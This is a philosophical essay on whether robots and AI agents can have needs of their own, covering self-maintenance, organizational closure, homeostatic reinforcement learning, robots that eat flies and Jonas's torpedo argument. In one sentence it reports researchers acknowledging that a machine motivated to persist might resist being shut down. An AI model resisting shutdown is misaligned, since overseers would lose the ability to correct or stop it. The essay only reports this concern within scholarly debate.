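This excludes some things that only seem to maintain themselves. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting wax and drawing it up the wick, but it doesn't make the wick.

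The freezing robot is a harder case. Its cells power the heater, and the heater stops ice from cracking either of them, so each helps preserve the other. But this loop protects the robot only from freezing, and nothing in the robot restores a worn bearing or a corroded wire.

Closure would explain where an organism's ends come from. A cat's heart has to pump because otherwise the rest of the cat breaks down, and then so does the heart. That standard doesn't depend on an owner's purpose or on ancestry, so it also covers the accidental rose. Seedlessness would not be one of the grapevine's own ends, even though growers selected it, because it does nothing to keep the vine going.

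Boden points out that the abstract definition of self-production can apply to businesses and whole societies as well as organisms. A firm recruits people who recruit and train their own successors, and it may outlast its founders. If self-production is enough for having needs, perhaps the firm needs revenue in its own right, not only for its staff and owners. Maturana and Varela held that a living system has to produce itself as a physical thing, with its own boundary. This would exclude most firms, but we would still have to explain why a physical boundary matters to having needs.

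Another problem is that explaining what keeps a thing going doesn't explain what is good for it. A honeybee's sting serves an end without being good for the bee that uses it, and someone could say the same about a cell's membrane. McLeod distinguishes between kinds of need, and closure gives us a reason to ascribe one kind, survival needs, because a thing with closure keeps itself in existence. It doesn't show that continuing to exist makes the thing's life go well.

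### Whether the organization has to be chemical

Neither self-production nor closure is defined in terms of carbon. Maturana and Varela accepted that people could in principle design and make a living system, although they had biochemical systems in mind. They did not regard Zeleny's model as alive, because its membrane was a pattern in a computer and not a physical boundary.

Boden likewise accepts that a living thing's biochemistry need not, in principle, use carbon, but she adds that carbon may be the only element that can form enough different complex, stable molecules. She also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued that any alien biochemistry would have to resemble ours in certain ways. For example, its molecules would drift about and match up by shape instead of moving along fixed channels to exact positions.

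These arguments are about what is feasible, and they may well be right, but they don't show that chemistry matters in itself. A set of machines that mined ore, smelted it, and made all their own parts, including the mining equipment, the furnaces and the chips, would use matter and energy to build and maintain itself without any biochemistry. It would not be alive by the wording of Boden's 1999 abstract, yet it would have the feature that seemed to explain why the cat and the accidental rose have needs. Jonas's claim that only living things have needs survives if we call these machines alive, but is probably false if we don't.

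The computer scientists Bishop and Nasuto (2026) make similar demands of robots in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They are mainly attacking the view that running the right program could make a machine conscious, but part of their case is about what a machine has at stake. What they call a "tin-can robot" has only weak embodiment, meaning that engineers made its sensors, motors and frame and connected them to a controller. In strong embodiment, the system's own activity produces and sustains its materials, structure and control processes. They argue that better cameras and a cleverer program make a tin-can robot's behaviour more complex but give it no interest in its own continued existence.

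They don't think that living material is enough either. Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by a network of living rat neurons in a dish. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but the robot showed no evidence of its own agency. The neurons presumably needed nutrients, but that doesn't mean the robot did.

Bishop and Nasuto also claim that no gradual improvement of machines could lead to the right kind of organization, and they compare adding mechanical parts to stacking bricks to reach the Moon. They rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that in a living system the activity of the whole produces and maintains every component. His student Aloisius Louie developed the mathematics and concluded that a system either has this kind of closure or lacks it.

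Closure being all-or-nothing doesn't mean that machines can't reach it. A piece of string either forms a loop or doesn't, but we can make a loop by tying one more knot. The argument that machines can't reach closure needs the further claim that closure can't come from mechanical parts at all. Its proponents think Rosen and Louie proved this, but the mathematics is disputed. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that Rosen's central proof is wrong.

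Strict closure also has trouble with some patients. A woman with a pacemaker depends on a part that her body neither makes nor repairs. Either she isn't closed, and so isn't alive in the relevant sense, or the pacemaker belongs to her surroundings. The second answer is more sensible, and it fits Boden's view that a prosthesis is not strictly alive. But a defender of the robot can then ask why its wheels don't belong to its surroundings too. The best reply is that the woman's body still maintains nearly everything else, whereas the robot maintains almost nothing, but an all-or-nothing account can't appeal to this difference of degree.

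Bishop and Nasuto nonetheless allow that a non-biological system could in principle have the right physical organization. So their objection is to the way engineers build robots now.

### Self-concern and artificial hunger

Others have asked what a machine would have to do to be more like an organism. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, defines self-concern as a system's tendency to respond to disturbances by bringing about states in which it can continue to maintain itself. This does not involve beliefs, desires or self-awareness, so a bacterium can have it. A machine that correctly identified threatening dogs 99% of the time but did nothing to avoid being damaged by one would lack self-concern.

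Sims argues that three features are necessary for self-concern in organisms, but not sufficient even together. They are easier to understand if we look for them in the freezing robot.

- Controlled energy traffic means that a system actively seeks resources and directs how it uses them to produce and maintain itself. The robot seeks charge and spends some of it on protecting its cells, but it produces none of its parts.
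- The parts of the body that meet the world must carry information about the outside and about the system's own condition at once. A wheel motor might do this, since it draws more current on a steep ramp and also when its bearing is worn.
- The system's parts must be nested, support one another over different timescales, and to some degree share a common fate. In the ordinary robot, the wheels are as good as new after the battery runs flat. In the freezing robot, they are not.

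The freezing robot comes closer to self-concern than the ordinary one, but it most clearly lacks self-production. For Sims, as for Jonas, an organism needs its surroundings because it constantly loses material and has to replace it from outside. But Sims sets no strictly biological requirement for machines, and processes that work in a similar way may be enough.

*AGI Needs Hunger*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require an internal energetic imperative, or "artificial hunger", to have real agency. AGI is a machine as capable as a person across most kinds of task. The paper contrasts organisms, which must keep acting to stay viable because their energy is limited, with current AI systems, which pursue objectives that people give them and are under no pressure of their own to persist.

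Whether this would give a machine needs depends on how engineers did it. They could give a program 1,000 units a day and halt it when the units run out. This is a kind of scarcity, but the units are numbers in memory, like the food in *Creatures*. Engineers could instead give a robot a small battery and leave it to find its own power, as Walter's robots did in 1950. The paper connects its proposal to physical self-maintenance, which is the more demanding part of the proposal. An energy shortage can threaten a machine's ability to maintain itself only if the machine already uses energy to maintain itself.

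### Robots that eat

Some robots already get their energy from food. Chris Melhuish, Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues in Bristol built one called EcoBot-II, which ran on dead flies. Its eight microbial fuel cells contained bacteria from sewage sludge. The bacteria broke down the flies and released electrons to an electrode. The electrons then flowed through the robot's circuits to a second electrode, where they combined with oxygen from the air. In endurance tests the team reported in 2006, the robot ran for 12 days. It moved toward light, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio about every 14 minutes.

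A later model, EcoBot-III, had 48 smaller fuel cells. It took in its own food, expelled waste, and ran for about a week.

Both robots metabolize in the sense that they have their own store of energy for behaviour. They don't metabolize in Boden's strongest sense, but the bacteria inside them do. The bacteria use part of the food to build and repair themselves, so they need it in the way Jonas had in mind. The robots use the electricity the bacteria produce to move and transmit. If a robot's bacteria die, it stops, and an engineer can restart it with a fresh culture.

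Like EcoBot-II, a cow relies on microbes to digest its food, and we don't conclude that only the microbes need grass. But the cow uses what the microbes release to build its own body, including the stomach they live in. EcoBot-II's electricity didn't repair its wheels or its fuel cells.

Other researchers have built robots that take in material instead of fuel. *Robot Metabolism*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025 by Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues, describes robots made of identical motorized bars that lengthen and shorten and join at the ends with magnets. Six bars can form a tetrahedron that crawls. When one such robot picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, it moved downhill more than 66.5% faster. The researchers argue that robots made from a few kinds of simple module could grow by taking parts from their surroundings or other machines, and could shed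 parts that break.

Each bar carries its own battery, so these robots store energy for behaviour, as EcoBot-II does, but what they take in also becomes part of the body. A robot that kept replacing its dead bars with fresh ones could in principle outlast all of its original parts, as an animal outlasts most of its molecules.

But the bars arrive finished. The robot can put a bar in place, but it can't make a motor, a magnet or a battery. This alone doesn't rule out metabolism, since animals also take in components that they can't make. Human cells can't make nine of the twenty standard amino acids in their proteins and have to get them from food. However, the cells assemble the amino acids into proteins, including some that are part of the machinery that assembles proteins. To metabolize in Boden's strongest sense, apart from her requirement of biochemistry, a robot would have to take in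 something less finished than a bar, such as plastic and copper, and make bars out of it with equipment that it could also rebuild.

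## Testing what a machine stands to lose

Even a robot that can't rebuild itself must stay within certain limits to keep working. According to *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, artificial agents must have enough energy, intact sensors, and motors at a suitable temperature. A system's viability range is the set of values within which it keeps working, and engineers can find it by testing. Suppose they find that the inspection robot works at any charge above zero and any motor temperature below 90 °C. We would then know what stops the robot, but not whether stopping is bad for it.

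### How much charge the robot must keep

What the robot requires at a given moment also depends on how fast its condition is changing and how long a correction takes. Suppose it is photographing a valve 20 minutes' drive from its dock. Driving uses 80 watts, so the trip back takes 80 × 20/60 = 26.7 Wh. If the display shows 40 Wh, the robot can spare 13.3 Wh, which is enough for 10 minutes of driving or 40 minutes of standing still before it has to leave.

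The robot must end its 10 minutes of driving no farther from the dock than it started. If it drives directly away, it has to turn round after five minutes to get back to that distance. Uncertainty also reduces the margin. If a blocked corridor could stretch the trip to the dock to 25 minutes, the robot must keep 33.3 Wh in reserve, which leaves enough for only 5 minutes of driving or 20 of standing.

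With 20 Wh left at the same valve, the robot still drives and takes photographs normally. It is inside its viability range, but it can no longer reach the dock. So in practice, the limit that matters is often the 26.7 Wh reserve rather than the zero charge at which the wheels stop.

This calculation supports the full claim that the robot needs to keep 26.7 Wh to reach the dock from this valve under its own power. But we can do the same calculation for a motorboat and its fuel, so it shows only what the robot requires to keep working, not that the robot has an end of its own.

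Whether a machine is "working" can also depend on somebody's purpose, since a robot with a flat battery still works well as the fire brigade's obstacle. We can set such purposes aside by asking what happens to the machine itself outside the range. When the inspection robot goes flat, a technician can push it to the dock and it gets back everything it lost, whereas nobody can revive a cat that has starved to death.

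A system that needs outside help can still have something to lose. A man whose heart has stopped can't restart it himself, though a bystander sometimes can, and his brain begins to deteriorate within minutes. The robot can sit in the corridor all week without similar damage. So we should ask both what it would take to restore the system and what gets worse in the meantime.

### Ashby's homeostat and Walter's tortoises

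W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, tried to explain how animals adapt without assuming that they have purposes. His *Design for a Brain* (1952) defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps certain "essential variables" within physiological limits. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. If it falls below about 0.07%, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, and the liver turns some of its stored glycogen into glucose. Falling glucose also stimulates the appetite.

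Ashby later equated survival with stability. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he wrote that a mouse survives some operation if it ends up in one of the states that correspond to a living mouse. This makes survival precise, but we can define stability for any set of states, including those in which a bath is warm.

Even a simple machine can return to a target. If we push a pendulum to the right, a force pulls it back to the left, and Ashby imagined a medieval scientist saying that the pendulum seeks the centre. He also described an automatic anti-aircraft gun that used radar echoes from its target and its own bursting shells to correct its aim. He was willing to call such machines goal-seeking. But if a pendulum can seek a goal in this sense, doing so is poor evidence of a need.

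A better test, suggested by one of Ashby's remarks about thermostats, is to ask whether a self-regulating machine depends on what it regulates. A working thermostat might keep a bath between 36 °C and 40 °C. If someone assembles it with one part reversed, the temperature runs away, limited only by such things as the melting point of the solder. The thermostat maintains the range from 36 °C to 40 °C, but it depends on its solder staying solid. In a cat these limits are closely connected, because the cat's cells depend on the body temperature it regulates.

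In the late 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a machine made of four connected electrical units. Each had a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current it sent to the others. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a stepping switch gave that unit new electrical settings at random. The switching continued until the settings kept all four magnets near the centre. Ashby called this ultrastability. An ultrastable machine corrects small disturbances directly, and when that fails, it changes how it corrects them.

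The homeostat didn't depend on what it regulated. Nothing was damaged when a magnet reached the end of its swing, and the electricity supply didn't depend on where the magnets were.

Di Paolo's lecture slides, *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (2006), raise a puzzle about Ashby's theory. If a variable is essential, how can it go out of bounds without killing the organism? And if it can, in what sense is it essential? Ashby's figures for glucose suggest an answer. The body releases adrenaline when glucose falls to 0.07%, before the tissues begin to starve at 0.06%. A variable can therefore pass the limit that triggers a response without reaching the limit at which the system fails. The homeostat had only the first kind of limit. The inspection robot has both, since it should head home when it has 26.7 Wh left and it stops at zero.

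Elmer and Elsie, the small robots that Walter built at about the same time and called tortoises, did depend on what they regulated. Each had a light sensor connected to a simple amplifier. With a full battery, a tortoise approached dim lights and turned away from bright ones. As the battery ran down, the amplifier became less sensitive, so the bright lamp in the tortoise's hutch no longer repelled it. The tortoise then drove in and connected to a charger. The low battery changed the steering directly, and no part of the circuit stored a number for the charge or a target for it. But a tortoise that missed its hutch stopped and stayed where it was until someone picked it up, like the inspection robot.

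Other researchers have continued Ashby's approach. In 2000 Di Paolo evolved controllers for robots that approached lights, selecting those that kept the activity of their artificial neurons within a range. When a neuron's activity left the range, its connections began to change. After Di Paolo swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots became unstable, but their connections kept changing until the robots approached lights again. In *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots* (2024), robots also adjusted how their sensors controlled their movements until they regained homeostasis in a changed environment. However, an artificial neuron doesn't wear out by being too active, so these robots, like the homeostat, could leave the range without harm.

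### Reward as a fall in drive

Walter wired the tortoise to respond to a low battery, but a machine can also learn to stay within its range. In reinforcement learning, a machine is trained by score, as the route planner was, with a numerical reward for each action. The designer usually decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculated the reward from the state of the body. They were modelling animals, but engineers have since used the idea for artificial agents.

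The theory treats each internal condition as one dimension of a space. The animal's present state is a point H in this space, and its ideal state, the set point, is another point H*. The "drive" D is the distance between the two:

> D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The plain letters h₁, h₂ and so on are current values, the starred letters are their targets, and the modeller chooses m and n. With m = n = 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. (The paper says this of m = n = 1, but those values just add the gaps together.) The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it brings about:

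> r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the inspection robot's charge is off target by 40% of its range, and its motor temperature by 30%. Its drive is √(40² + 30²) = 50. It has time either to reduce the charge gap to 10% or to cool its motors to their target temperature.

| | Charge gap | Temperature gap | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 30 | 50 | |
| After charging | 10 | 30 | 31.6 | 18.4 |
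| After full cooling | 40 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

Both actions close a gap by 30 points, but charging earns more because squaring gives extra weight to the larger gap. If the drive added the gaps without squaring them, each action would earn 30.

The answer also depends on how the designer scales the two conditions, since there is no natural way to convert degrees into watt-hours. If the designer decides that the acceptable temperature range is half as wide, the same overheating counts as 60 points. The drive is then 72.1, charging earns 11.3 and cooling earns 32.1, so the robot should cool its motors first, even though nothing about the motors or the battery has changed. To find out which is more urgent for keeping the robot working, we have to go back to the viability arithmetic and see whether overheating or a low battery would stop it sooner.

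Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximizing these rewards also minimizes deviations from the set point, provided the agent discounts later rewards, meaning it gives them less weight. Without discounting, rises and falls in drive cancel out. If the robot's drive goes from 50 up to 90 and then down to 20, its rewards are −40 and +70, which total 30, the same as it would earn by going straight to 20 and staying there. The totals are equal even if a drive of 90 means the motors are close to burning out. If the second reward counts for 90% of its value, the detour earns 23, while the direct route still earns 30.

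The theory also explains why animals act before anything is wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals were given a cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents that earned rewards by reducing drive learned the same response to the cue. A robot that learned this way might charge early on evenings when its round would take it far from the dock.

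But the proof works for any set point, even an empty battery.

### Machines that are easier to damage

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, pointed out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. As Sims notes, they doubted that an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders in a way that destroys its ability to follow later ones. They proposed machines that would have their own goal of self-preservation, which organisms pursue through homeostasis.

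Man and Damasio suggested making the bodies of such machines from soft materials. In a passage quoted by Nerdist, an entertainment news site, they describe an existing electronic "skin" made of stretchy material containing droplets of liquid metal. A tear changes how well the skin conducts electricity across the damaged area, so a robot could register the damage. A steel robot can scrape along a wall without any such signal. Man and Damasio expected their machines to work better across different environments and to have something equivalent to feelings, but whether the machines would have needs is a separate question. Their paper was a proposal and did not report on a machine they had built.

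A skin that detects when it is torn gives the robot information, but not yet anything to lose. The robot would have more at stake if a tear let coolant escape, which overheated the motors and made it harder to reach the repair bay. Man has since used "vulnerability" for this kind of loop, in which a worsening condition weakens the ability to correct it. Walter's tortoises had a simple form of it, since a flat battery also stops the wheels that would carry the tortoise to its charger. However, making a machine easier to destroy may not be enough to give it needs, as with the freezing robot.

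In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to build a vulnerable learner in software. They complained that earlier researchers, including Di Paolo, had made systems keep arbitrary values within a range and merely labelled those values "homeostatic". They wanted these values to affect how well the system itself worked.

Their system was a small neural network that learned to recognize images of handwritten digits. The digits also affected its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. The procedure, repeated every 100 images or so, was this:

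1. The network guesses which digit the current image shows.
2. If the guess is 5 or higher, the digit offers a small increase in the learning rate. If it is 4 or lower, it offers a small decrease.
3. The program simulates retraining the network on recent images, once at the offered rate and once at the current rate.
4. It accepts the offer only if the offered rate gives better accuracy.

The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly picking two digits and swapping their labels, so that every image of a 0 could become a 9 and every 9 a 0. They compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and another whose rate changed at random, running 20 trials of each.

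With no swaps, the constant learning rate worked best. Up to about 10 swaps per pass through the training images, the self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate than the constant-rate one. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. When quiet and unstable periods alternated, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly in the unstable periods but was slow to lower it afterwards.

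Man and colleagues acknowledged that they used only two simple sets of images and shuffled labels without introducing new kinds of image. They also acknowledged that they didn't compare their method with standard ones, such as Adam, that adjust the size of each learning step.

The experiment partly meets the researchers' own complaint, because the learning rate affects how well the network learns, whatever anyone calls it. But it is much less clear that the network needed anything for itself. The researchers decided that a 7 would raise the rate and a 3 would lower it, and they programmed the choice between rates to depend on accuracy. They describe the object of the game as simply to keep playing, yet their published algorithm runs in a loop with no exit, so the network keeps playing however badly it does.

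### Agents that can run out of time

In more recent experiments, an agent's failure to regulate itself can end the run. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used Keramati and Gutkin's kind of reward to study when simulated agents share food. In one experiment, a "Possessor" can fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and either eat it or carry it to a "Partner" trapped at the other end. Each agent's energy level has a set point of 0, falls by 0.003 at every time step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The run ends if either agent's level goes above 1 or below −1.

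A Partner that starts with an energy level of 0 and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps. In one set of trials, the Possessor could observe signs of the Partner's energy level, but its reward depended only on its own energy level. These runs lasted between 295 and 368 steps on average, about as long as we would expect if the Possessor never passed any food.

Yoshida and Man then coupled the agents by adding half of the Partner's estimated drive to the Possessor's own. The Possessor learned to estimate the Partner's energy from its outward signs, and the average run lasted between 2,147 and 2,812 steps. So in these simulations, the Possessor didn't respond to information about the Partner's low energy by sharing until that low energy also reduced its own reward. This result concerns motivation and leaves open whether the Partner needed food, since the program reset and began another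 run when the Partner's energy passed −1.

A version in which both agents can move comes closer to vulnerability because, at least within the simulation, low energy makes it harder for an agent to recover. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can't move, so it can't fetch food, and the other agent has to feed it.

Later that year, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) cited this result in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* to support the more general proposal that two conditions of having a body help explain why organisms cope with new situations and care for one another. The first is that a body is part of its environment, so the environment can change how it senses, decides and acts. The second is that a body drifts toward states from which it can't recover unless it works against the drift. The paper sets out a framework for studying these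 conditions but reports no experiment.

Several of its definitions are useful for judging machines. A *terminal state* is one that no action can leave. An agent keeps its *integrity* as long as it can avoid such states. It is *vulnerable* to the extent that changes to its sensors, motors or decision-making make a terminal state more likely. If we count a flat battery in the corridor as terminal, the inspection robot loses its integrity when its charge falls below 26.7 Wh at the distant valve, even though it keeps driving for a while.

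It is less clear whether a flat battery should count as a terminal state. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an outside reset can't undo a terminal state, which would exclude the stranded robot, since a technician can recharge it. But they add that a state is terminal relative to the agent, even if outside help could restore some of its parts. On that reading the robot qualifies, as would a torch with a flat battery if it were an agent. The stricter reading seems better for our purpose, because otherwise a machine could have a terminal state just because it lacks an arm to plug itself in.

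The paper also claims that the conditions of embodiment *necessitate* a drive to maintain oneself. This is too strong if it means that anything in danger of falling apart has such a drive. An ice sculpture is in danger of melting but has no drive to prevent it. A drive may be necessary for an agent to last, but a machine's fragility doesn't show that it has one. Nor would the drive alone show that lasting is good for the machine.

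Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulations in which low energy blurs an agent's vision, weakens its motors or limits how much it can compute. They acknowledge that a machine motivated to persist might resist being shut down, but they think powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes something similar for ordinary robots. It would give an agent internal variables for energy, motor strain and heat, and add a penalty when these leave their preferred ranges. A number, λ, sets how much the penalty counts against success at the task. The aim is to stop an agent from making up for internal breakdown by doing its job well. If the program simply subtracts the weighted penalty from the task reward, whether this works depends on the λ that someone at the refinery chooses. Suppose a photograph of a leaking valve earns 100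 points and draining the battery carries a penalty of 60λ. With λ = 1, the robot drains its battery to get the photograph, and with λ = 2 it goes home.

### Who chose the target?

An obvious objection to all of these machines is that a programmer chose their target values. Yoshida and Man's agents keep their energy near 0 because the researchers set 0 as the target, so keeping it there seems to be the researchers' goal and not the agents'.

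The usual reply is that we didn't choose our targets either. Evolution set human body temperature at about 37 °C, and we still need warmth. If a system's targets must be set by the system itself to be its own, then our temperature target isn't ours. This is a good reply to the objection as it stands, which repeats the mistake of dismissing a machine's needs because somebody made it.

But a better version of the objection is that a programmer can set a machine's targets to any number, while evolution could not set ours just anywhere. Animals whose bodies settled at a temperature that damaged their cells left fewer descendants, so the targets that remain are mostly close to what bodies depend on. Sims points out that even when simulated agents evolve, designers choose the simulation's parameters and the standard of fitness, whereas uncertainty in a natural environment has real consequences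 for whatever lives there.

We can test how much a target matters by changing it and leaving everything else alone. If an illness moved a woman's temperature target to 43 °C and her body reached it, she would probably die. If an engineer changes the inspection robot's charge target to zero, the robot strands itself. If Yoshida and Man had changed their energy target from 0 to 0.5, the agents would have acted to keep a number near 0.5, and nothing more serious would have happened as long as that number stayed below 1.

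The robot's programmer chose the target for its charge, but no programmer can make the wheels turn without power. In the simulation, the researchers chose the energy limits that end a run, and these differ between versions. In the version with a row of five positions, a run ends if an agent's energy goes above 1, so overeating is fatal. In the version where both agents move freely, a run ends only if the energy falls too low. Yoshida and Man say that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary but fundamental to an agent's viability. That is true of body temperature, but in their simulations it is true only because of the rule they wrote for ending a run.

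A machine could also learn its targets. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires*, from December 2025, criticizes fixed set points as restrictive. Its model learns what normal movement is like and treats departures from it as possible faults. The programmer no longer has to set the target, but the learned one may be bad. If the inspection robot had a bent wheel throughout its training, it would presumably learn that limping is normal and might then register a repair as a fault.

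Evolved targets can also mislead. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use the taste and texture of food to estimate what it will do for them, and that this may explain why they overeat very palatable food. A man who eats a third slice of cake may lower his brain's estimate of his drive without getting anything he needs. So evolving does not make a target a need.

The objection is therefore stronger against simulated energy levels than against real batteries. A robot's physical limits are facts about the robot, whoever wrote its program, and they determine what it requires to keep working. But we counted continued existence as an organism's own end because the organism produces itself, and that reason doesn't apply to a robot that can't rebuild itself.

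### Variables labelled "need"

Researchers often use the word "need" for a number in a program. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave a small humanoid robot called Nao two such numbers, "energy" and "hydration", each ranging from 0 to 100. Each fell by 0.1 every quarter of a second, or 24 points a minute. With both starting at 80, they wrote, the robot "will die after 3 min 20 s" unless it finds food and drink.

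Red plastic balls served as food and green ones as drink. Each "bite" restored 10 points, enough for another 25 seconds. The robot chose between food and drink based on the size of each deficit and how large the nearest ball of each color appeared to its camera. It could therefore go to a close red ball even when its drink deficit was somewhat larger than its food deficit. This setup suited the researchers' aim of comparing methods of making decisions, but the balls didn't charge the robot's battery, and real water could have damaged its circuits.

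The practice of attributing needs to robots is older than Nao. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* describes a model by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues in which a robot's physiological needs included hunger and sex. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* uses "needs" as another word for a robot's drives. Each drive has an activation level, below which it has no effect on behaviour. If the level is 20, the robot is motivated to eat when its "hunger" is 25 but not when it is 15. The designers could rename this variable "boredom" without changing the robot's behaviour.

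More generous descriptions of a machine can presuppose that it has needs. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) describes a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as handling a "distressed" state by going back to its charger and so returning to a "flourishing" one. Unlike Nao's hydration, the Roomba's low charge is real. But saying that a charged vacuum cleaner flourishes, as Anscombe's plants do, assumes that it has a good of its own.

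A simple precaution is to replace the label with something meaningless and see what is still true. If we rename Nao's hydration "counter B", the robot has to reach a green ball before counter B gets to zero or the trial ends, and nothing in that description sounds like thirst. If we rename the charge variable in the inspection robot's program, the wheels still stop when the battery is empty, because the robot requires charge to keep moving, whatever the program calls it and even if the gauge is wrong.

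## Finding what in a robot has the need

Suppose for now that robots have needs, and that the inspection robot needs charge in its own right when it stops in a corridor with an empty battery. An engineer who points and says "it needs charging" could mean the battery, the onboard computer, the machine on wheels, or that machine together with the planner in the data center. She could also be reporting a need of the refinery, which owns the robot and uses it to check valves. In practice she has no reason to choose, because the remedy in every case is to plug in a cable.

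The choice between the planner and the machine in the corridor matters when they would need different remedies. If the planner has the need, the engineer can meet it by connecting the planner to another robot with a full battery, or end it by deleting the planner. If the machine has the need, neither would help.

### Jonas's torpedo

Jonas thought that no part of a machine could have a purpose of its own, and that the whole machine couldn't either. His example was a torpedo that steers itself toward a ship, the kind of device that the founders of cybernetics liked to cite. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, reconstructs the argument. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

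1. If a torpedo has a human pilot, the purpose of hitting the ship is the pilot's. The torpedo is her instrument.
2. Suppose a regulator takes her place, turning signals from the sensors into movements of the rudder. The regulator has no purpose of its own. Like any other mechanical part, it can't hold off its own decay.
3. The remaining parts have no purposes either. So if the self-steering torpedo has a purpose, it must belong to the torpedo as a whole.
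4. But the torpedo and its pilot were never one purposive whole. They were a person and a tool.
5. Replacing the pilot with a device that does the same steering can't make the torpedo into one.
6. So the self-steering torpedo has no purpose except that of the people who use it.

The argument is about purpose, but it bears on need, since Jonas thought animals act for purposes only because they need things.

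A whole often has what all of its parts lack, so the argument would be weak if it assumed that this can't happen. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, point out that a clock keeps time although its fusee, a grooved cone that evens out the pull of the mainspring, doesn't, and that an aeroplane flies although its engines don't. Organizational closure is another example. In Zeleny's model cell, the whole network keeps the cell going, although no single link or catalyst does.

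Jonas can accept all this, because steps 4 and 5 are about torpedoes, not wholes in general. The trouble is in step 5. The torpedo and its pilot aren't one purposive whole, presumably because the pilot has a life apart from the torpedo. She could fall asleep, change sides or climb out. None of this is true of the regulator, so the best reason for denying that the piloted torpedo is a single purposive thing doesn't apply to the self-steering one.

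Something that replaces an outside helper can sometimes become part of what it helps. When a man's heart stops, a rescuer can keep his blood moving by pressing on his chest, and nobody would call the two of them one organism. If surgeons later give him a donated heart, it moves his blood as the rescuer did, but it becomes part of him.

A defender of Jonas will answer that the heart is alive and the regulator isn't. That may be right, but then the torpedo argument isn't enough by itself. Only the remark in step 2 that the torpedo's parts can't hold off decay excludes it, which repeats Jonas's claim about metabolism. If some machine did maintain itself, the story of the pilot would give us no further reason to deny that it had purposes.

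Sachs reaches a similar view. He thinks Jonas was right that the kind of feedback in a torpedo can't explain why organisms need things, but wrong to conclude that no circular process could. Jonas said organisms have "needful freedom", meaning that they are at once independent of their surroundings and dependent on them. According to Sachs, organizational closure explains the independence, and the flow of matter and energy through the organism explains the dependence. By contrast, a torpedo's regulator keeps it on course but doesn't maintain any of its parts.

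The torpedo is also a convenient example for Jonas. It blows itself up when it succeeds, so it is hard to see what it could need for its own sake. The inspection robot is at least a better candidate, because it returns to its dock after a successful night's work.

Others reject Jonas's conclusion without appealing to anything like metabolism. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes a "synthetic teleology" in which a system would develop goals through its own dynamics, keep to them under disturbance, revise them when necessary, and evaluate its own results. The system's purposes would rest on regulation that engineers had built into it rather than on metabolism or natural selection.

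Suppose the inspection robot's planner found the same corridor blocked every night for a month, then stopped checking the valves there and started checking a row of pumps that nobody had asked it to check. We might agree that checking the pumps was now the planner's own goal. But the planner would still be in the data center and the empty battery in the refinery. Even if a machine has goals of its own, the part that has them may not be the part that needs charge.

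### Needs as belonging to the embodied agent

A natural alternative is that needs belong to the embodied agent as a whole. A cat needs food, and the cat hunts, eats and starves. Its brain does none of these things, although the cat couldn't hunt without it. By analogy, if anything in a robot needs charge, it is whatever drives to the dock, charges and stops without power. That is the whole robot, since its computer only receives and sends signals.

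Philosophers known as enactivists have developed this view furthest. They hold that having a mind depends on what a living body does in its surroundings, not on processing inside the head. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, apply the idea to goals. They base biological norms on the self-maintenance of the whole system, whereas most philosophers who explain meaning by such norms base them on evolutionary history, much as in the argument from function about the maple's leaves. They describe a goal as a temporary attractor, a state that the system's activity tends toward for a while, and they connect each goal to self-maintenance through relations of means and ends. When a cat crouches beside a mouse hole, its goal for the moment is to stay still. It stays still to catch the mouse, and it catches mice to keep itself alive. A small circuit in the brain may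 control the crouching, but we can't explain why moving would be a mistake without mentioning the whole cat.

*What does it mean to be an agent?* similarly treats goals as stable states that an autonomous system reaches and then preserves by making compensating changes. The system consists of modules that each regulate a few others, and a module can help to pursue a goal without having one itself.

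Even Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics, placed part of an animal's control outside its nervous system. In a passage Sachs quotes, Wiener describes processes that pass from the nervous system into the muscles and return through the sense organs. The inspection robot's steering also runs in a loop, from the computer to the wheels, across the floor, into the camera and back to the computer.

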